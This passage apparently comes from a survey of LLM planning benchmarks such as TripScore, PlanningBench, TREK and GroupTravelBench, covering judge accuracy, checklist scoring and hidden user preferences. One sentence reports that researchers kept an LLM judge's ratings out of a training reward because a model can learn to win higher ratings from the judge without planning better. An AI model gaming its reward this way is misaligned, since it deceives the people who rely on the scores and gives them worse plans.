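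LLM judges did worse in TripScore, where they had to choose between two workable itineraries. Their choices matched those of the majority of travel experts 54% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, not much better than guessing. Choosing between two good plans is harder than noticing an invented flight, which may explain the difference from TravelBench. Qu and colleagues also left the LLM's ratings out of the reward when they trained their own model, because a model can learn to get higher ratings from the judge instead of planning better.

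PlanningBench is designed to combine varied problems with checkable answers. An LLM generates each problem from a chosen type of task and a sample of basic, medium and hard constraints, and each problem comes with a checklist. If a test model solves the problem completely, the generator makes a harder version. Human auditors found that 86% of the generated problems needed at most minor changes.

The best of the 18 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, met 92.4% of the checklist items, but it met every item on only 63.2% of the 467 problems. Another LLM, GPT-oss-120b, checks the answers against the checklist. This is easier than judging overall quality, but the results are less certain than those from TravelPlanner's script or TREK's fixed rules.

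PlanningBench may also be easier for solvers than its scores suggest. Each problem contains all the necessary information, and many have a single best answer. Errors of calculation or assignment, which a solver would prevent, caused between 61% and 84% of the models' failures, while omitted constraints caused at most 20%. The generator also adjusts difficulty to what an LLM finds hard, which may not be hard for a solver. Only LLMs were tested, so nobody knows how well a solver with oracle translation would do. The range of tasks would be the main obstacle, because no one could write sample code for every constraint in more than 30 types of problem, and an LLM would have to work out most of the formulations itself.

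TREK does without an LLM judge by keeping its requests closed, which is also what would make it easy for a script.

Another approach is to keep exact scoring but withhold part of the problem from the agent. GroupTravelBench gives each member of a group private preferences, which the agent has to discover through conversation before it can balance them. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) adds hidden trade-offs to existing travel and shopping benchmarks, so that the user would accept a compromise that the request doesn't mention. A planner receives the request, a catalogue of options and a written specification, and returns the first valid plan it finds that meets the specification. The scoring uses the user's actual preferences, so a plan can meet the specification and still be one the user would reject. The planner in these experiments is an LLM. A solver could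 probably replace it, but something else would still have to work out what the user would accept.
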